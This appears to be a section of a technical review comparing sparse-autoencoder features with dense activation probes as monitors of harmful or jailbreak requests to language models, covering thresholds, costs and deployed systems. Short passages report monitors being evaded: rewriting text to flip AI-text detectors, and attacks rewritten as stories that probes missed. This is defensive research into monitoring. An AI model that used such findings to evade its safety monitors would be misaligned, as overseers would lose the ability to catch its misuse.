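A monitor can also separate raising an alert from explaining it. A large combination of features or a dense probe screens every text, and a few readable features then help a reviewer understand the flagged texts. If the first stage is a dense probe, the SAE only has to process the texts it flags.

The weakness of this design is that the features in the explanation may not be what caused the alert. Suppose a dense probe has learned to recognise the wording of a common jailbreak. It flags a request about picking locks that uses this wording, and the second stage shows a strong feature for "breaking into buildings". The reviewer will probably take that as the reason, although the probe would also have flagged a cake recipe with the same wording. To check, the reviewer can remove the part about locks and run the first stage again. If the score hardly changes, the feature in the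 explanation did not cause the alert.

If both stages use the same features, the monitor can calculate exactly how much each one contributed, and the explanation should use those contributions. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that weights alone are a poor substitute. It measured how a detector's score changed when the same request appeared with different context or formatting. On average, features chosen because they repeatedly rose or fell across these variants contributed about twice as much to the changes as the features with the largest weights.

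Even so, 20 features chosen this way accounted for only 43% of the total contribution on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B, counting both positive and negative contributions. Choosing features by their measured contributions on other variants captured more than 90%. The study also resets the selected features to their original values to see whether this reverses a wrong decision. This test changes only the detector's calculation, so it can help explain an alert but not the language model's answer.

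Sometimes no short list of features can explain an alert. The AI-text team gave Gemini the ten features that pushed a document's score furthest towards "AI" and the ten that pushed it furthest towards "human", and allowed it up to three attempts to change the result by rewriting the document. On peer reviews, this worked on 60% and 97% of documents for two of the detectors but only 22% for the third. The team found that the third detector's evidence was spread over about 150 features, too many for a ten-feature list to capture.

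The second stage can also reduce recall if reviewers dismiss alerts that have no readable explanation. Suppose the combination catches 95% of harmful texts, but the explanatory features fire on only 70% of those. If reviewers dismiss the other 30%, recall falls to $0.95 \times 0.70$, or about 67%. Reviewers should therefore read the full exchange whenever the second stage finds nothing.

### Adding what the features miss

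The last design keeps the labelled features and adds one unlabelled input for the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues first trained a separate logistic regression on the residual, which gave each text a probability of harm, $r$. They then fitted the usual L1-penalised detector with $r$ as an extra input:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i + w_r\, r$$

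Adding the residual closed the gap where features alone had done worse than raw activations. The reviewer still gets a labelled contribution from each feature, plus one unlabelled contribution, $w_r r$, from the residual. If an alert scores 2.4 and the residual contributes 1.7, the features account for less than a third of the score.

The residual alone also did about as well as the features or the raw activations. The team didn't investigate why, but suggests that the SAE's sparsity penalty may be responsible, because it makes feature values too small. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of some feature's direction and the SAE gives that feature the value 8. The other 2 units stay in the residual, and a classifier can recover the same signal by giving them five times the weight it would give the full 10.

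The residual may therefore repeat evidence that already has a label, and fitting could put more weight on the unlabelled copy. A developer could guard against this by penalising $w_r$ more than the other weights, or by fitting the features first and using the residual only to correct the remaining errors. It would also be sensible to calculate $r$ for each training text with a classifier that wasn't trained on that text. Otherwise $r$ will look more reliable during training than it is on new texts, and the detector will give it too much weight.

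## Choosing a detector for a given monitoring job

The choice among these designs depends on how harmful a missed case or a false alarm would be, who has to understand an alert, and how many labelled examples there are. A developer should work these out before fitting anything. This usually narrows the choice to a few designs, which the developer can then test on the same data at the same false-positive rate.

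### Pricing misses and false alarms

Kramár and colleagues had to put numbers on both kinds of error when they built their detectors of cyberattack requests. They set each detector's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach worked. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

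These weights seem to treat attacks as unimportant, but they apply to rates, and attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. One point of false alarms is then about 10,000 conversations, while ten points of misses is 10 attacks, so the weights price one missed attack at about 1,000 false alarms. In the notation of Munigety's cost formula, where $p$ is the share of harmful conversations,

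$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}} = \frac{w_{\text{miss}}}{w_{\text{false}}}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{5}{50}\times 9{,}999 \approx 1{,}000$$

If attacks were ten times rarer, one miss would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms under the same weights. A developer who borrows another team's weights should therefore redo this calculation for their own traffic.

The team's choice of a weight of 2 also affects who gets false alarms. The team was willing to flag a legitimate security question occasionally, but almost never an ordinary request, so people who work in security will get more than their share of them.

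How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alert triggers. Blocking an answer fails a user, a human review takes minutes, and a second automatic check uses only some computation. In one version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues let the first stage pass about 10% of traffic to a better classifier, but a monitor that refused 10% of requests would be useless.

### Who has to understand an alert

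If an alert only triggers another program, nobody reads the explanation, so a dense probe is the natural choice. A feature label is more useful to a human reviewer, mainly because it points to a place in the text. Anyone who has to defend the decision to an auditor or the affected user needs an explanation that gives the actual reason for it.

For that last job, there is a good argument for using a readable detector instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. The explanation attached to a dense probe can name a feature that had nothing to do with the alert, as in the lock-picking example. A detector built from a few features avoids this problem because its score is the sum of the listed contributions. The feature labels can still be wrong, but a developer can test them in advance.

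The usual objection to a readable detector is that it catches less. The difference needs to be measured for each job, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Readability is little reason to choose a sum of a thousand features, which is too long for anyone to follow.

### How many labelled examples there are

A developer with no labelled examples can search the feature labels or ask a language model whether each text is harmful. With a handful of labelled examples, features should have an advantage over raw activations, because each feature is supposed to stand for one concept and fitting the detector only requires picking out the relevant ones.

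Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 tasks. They trained detectors on between 2 and 1,024 examples. In separate tests, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

For the first two tests, the team again chose methods by validation score, as a developer would have to, once with SAE features among the options and once without. Someone who tried many SAEs and reported the best test score would find an advantage by luck alone.

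On average, features added nothing at any training-set size or class balance, even though they were selected on up to 40 tasks in some settings. Randomly flipping labels makes the validation scores unreliable too, so the team directly compared logistic regression on raw activations with a 128-feature detector. Features again showed no meaningful advantage.

All the detectors in the study read layer 20, which the team picked because the ordinary methods did best there. This choice may have put the feature-based detectors at a disadvantage. A concept might have a clean feature in another layer, and reading the wrong layer would hurt a detector limited to a few features more than a dense probe, which can combine many weak signals.

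When training examples were scarce, Tillman and Mossing got the best results from a dense probe run on the passage with a question about it attached. With plenty of examples, max-pooled features did about as well. Asking GPT-4o directly, with no training, was a strong baseline, but every kind of trained detector could beat it given enough data. The trained detectors' advantage was largest in detecting wrong answers to factual questions, where the model would have had to detect its own mistakes.

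A monitor that stops an answer partway through can be built without labeling every token, which would be very expensive. Fang and colleagues choose features using labels for whole texts. Cunningham and colleagues also label whole exchanges, and train their probe on its average score over a sliding window of tokens. Without the averaging, a stray high score on a single token could flag a harmless exchange.

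### Testing the candidates side by side

A reasonable shortlist of detectors is the best single feature, a set of about 20 features, a large set of features, and a good dense probe. The quality of the dense probe matters because Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the design they selected, which scores ten-token windows and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Neither probe was trained on long prompts. A feature-based detector could easily beat the averaging probe on such prompts and still perform poorly.

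The developer should train all the candidate detectors on the same texts, then set each detector's threshold on a second group of texts and measure recall on a third. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the second and third groups different, using harmless non-coding prompts to set thresholds and harmless coding prompts for the final test. Such a test can reveal when a threshold suits only one kind of traffic.

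They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best validation score. In the median case, this lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for replacing the simplest design with the best. Developers with limited time would therefore gain more from improving the design than from trying more starting points.

A false-positive rate of 0.05% takes a lot of data to measure. At that rate, 100,000 harmless texts should produce about 50 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the measured rate could easily be 0.04% or 0.06%. A measured recall of 75% on 100 harmful texts also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

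The developer should also measure how long reviewers take on a sample of each candidate's alerts. The developer can then drop any candidate that is no better than another on recall, review time or running cost, and choose among the rest based on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful. Three monitors each flag 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 500, but they differ in recall and in how long their alerts take to review. These numbers are invented.

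| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Alerts | Minutes per alert | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 55 | 555 | 1 | 555 |
| 20 features | 70 | 570 | 2 | 1,140 |
| 1,000 features | 75 | 575 | 3 | 1,725 |

The largest monitor catches 20 more harmful conversations than the single feature but takes 1,170 more minutes of a reviewer's time, an average of 58.5 minutes for each extra catch. Each extra catch takes 39 minutes when going from one feature to 20, and 117 minutes when going from 20 to 1,000. Two hours of a reviewer's time is worth spending to catch one more request about building a weapon, but probably not to catch one more insult.

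Now suppose the reviewers have only 555 minutes. They can get through all of the single feature's alerts and find 55 harmful conversations. With the largest monitor, they have time for 185 of the 575 alerts. If they take these in random order, they will find about

$$185 \times \frac{75}{575} \approx 24$$

The monitor with the higher recall has found fewer than half as many.

Random order wastes information, though, because the monitor has already given every alert a score. Suppose reviewers start with the highest scores, and the harmful conversations lie mostly near the top:

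| Alerts, highest score first | Harmful among them | Found so far | Minutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
| 61–185 | 20 | 60 | 555 |
| 186–575 | 15 | 75 | 1,725 |

The reviewers now find 60 in the same 555 minutes, slightly more than with the single feature. A perfect ranking would put all 75 at the top, and the reviewers would finish in 225 minutes.

In the table, a random harmful alert outscores a random false alarm about 83% of the time, but a developer can't assume that the ranking will be this good. A monitor may have an AUROC well above 0.83 over all traffic and still rank its alerts badly, because its false alarms are the harmless conversations it scores highest. The developer should measure the ranking on alerts that people have already reviewed.

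Reviewing only the top 185 alerts amounts to raising the threshold until the monitor flags about 0.0125% of harmless conversations instead of 0.05%. So when reviewers' time is the limit, it makes more sense to compare what each monitor finds in the same amount of review time, because comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate is misleading.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed review times. Even if reviewers read its alerts in random order, the largest monitor would match the single feature if each alert took about 1.3 minutes to review instead of 3. If an alert from either monitor took one minute, reviewers using the largest monitor would find about 72 harmful conversations in 555 minutes. The review times could well be close, since a careful reviewer may have to read the whole conversation whichever monitor flagged it.

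If a dense probe also caught 75 conversations and its alerts took the same three minutes to review, the developer would have no reason to run the thousand-feature monitor, which also needs an SAE. A large combination is therefore worth using only if it catches more than a dense probe or its labels save reviewers time.

### Large combinations against dense probes

Large combinations of features rarely catch more on ordinary classification tasks. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the win rate of max-pooled features fell from 19.6% to 8.7% when an attention probe was included in the comparison. These percentages match nine and four wins out of 46 tasks (the paper says the team sampled 60), so they rest on very few wins. But the features did sometimes win, and a developer who already has an SAE loses little by including them in the test.

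Better SAEs might produce better detectors, but the study found little evidence of this. The team compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024, all on Gemma-2-2B. The newer types gave slightly better detectors, but the trend was not statistically significant. The team also points out that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might only slightly help a classifier that has to detect one known concept.

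The most negative results come from Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author preprint from 2026. It presents SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Dense probes won on every model:

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
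| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman reports that the gap remained with other layers, larger dictionaries and nonlinear classifiers. Detectors given both the features and the raw activations achieved between 88% and 106% of the dense probe's performance, so adding features sometimes improved performance slightly and sometimes reduced it.

The proposed cause is the SAE's training objective, which rewards reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations. Suppose the topic of a text moves the activations by 10 units in one direction, and harmful intent moves them by 1 unit in another. Dropping the intent direction adds at most 1 to the squared error, while dropping the topic direction adds 100. An SAE limited to a few features per token will keep the topic, although only the intent matters for monitoring. A dense probe can use the intent direction because it reads the original activations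 directly.

This explanation fits Smith and colleagues' finding that reconstruction lost information about harmful intent. It fits the size of the gaps less well, since three of Rahman's four are above 0.2 and Smith and colleagues' losses from reconstruction were all below 0.05. The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is also slightly worse than guessing. A fitted detector should do better than that unless the test prompts differ sharply from the training prompts or something is wrong with the SAE or the way the detector uses it. The direction of the result agrees with most earlier work, but other researchers need to check the exact numbers.

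Rahman still recommends using features to explain flagged prompts, but using raw activations to detect them. The dense probe used for detection had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among their ten most active. The 98% would be more informative alongside the corresponding figure for harmless prompts flagged by mistake. If most of those also have such a feature, the explanations won't help a reviewer distinguish them from harmful prompts.

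### What the research teams recommend

Teams that have built both kinds of detector give different advice, partly because they had different jobs in mind. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that their features did not always beat raw activations on human-written prompts, and they suggest using raw activations where performance matters most.

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further and moved much of their effort away from SAEs. They say the detection results alone would not have persuaded them to do this, but other groups had found that simpler methods also did better at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The team argues that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods, and that the successes so far mostly involve simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression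 (a pattern for searching text). The team still expects SAEs to help people explore puzzling model behaviour, and it admits that it is hard to tell which of their flaws are fundamental and which can be fixed.

OpenAI's Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE features only when a company can train an SAE beforehand but can't run extra computation on each conversation. If it can do neither, they recommend an ordinary dense probe. If it can run extra computation on each conversation, they recommend a dense probe with a question attached. Their SAE was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, and that much training makes sense only if many monitors share the SAE.

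They prefer features to ordinary dense probes, but this may partly reflect the benefit of using every token, since they did not test an attention probe. They also observed informally that a much smaller language model, fine-tuned on a larger moderation dataset, matched or slightly beat all of their methods.

Goodfire is the only one of the four teams to recommend features after testing them against attention probes, and it bases that recommendation on the Rakuten result on real messages. A developer who has to train on synthetic data therefore has the most reason to include features when comparing detectors, along with a small fine-tuned text classifier.

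### What laboratories deploy

The raw-activation probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in January 2026 are each part of a larger system. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes now running in Gemini, recommend setting two thresholds for the probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends it to a language model to classify if it scores in between.

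In tests, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The same arrangement would suit human review, with people reading only the conversations for which the probe's score is inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues' results show where the money goes in such a system. Before they used probes, their first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much per exchange as the second-stage model, and about 10% of exchanges went on to the second stage. Taking the second model's cost as 1, the average cost per exchange was

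$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Most of the expense came from screening harmless traffic. The final system screens with a linear probe instead and needs about an eighth of the earlier system's computation.

The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which it scored the traffic without affecting any answers. Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers had a flag rate of 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight of the team's test questions about weapons.

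Neither team claims that probes are enough by themselves. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 21%. Both systems send doubtful cases to another classifier, which works without a readable explanation from the probe.
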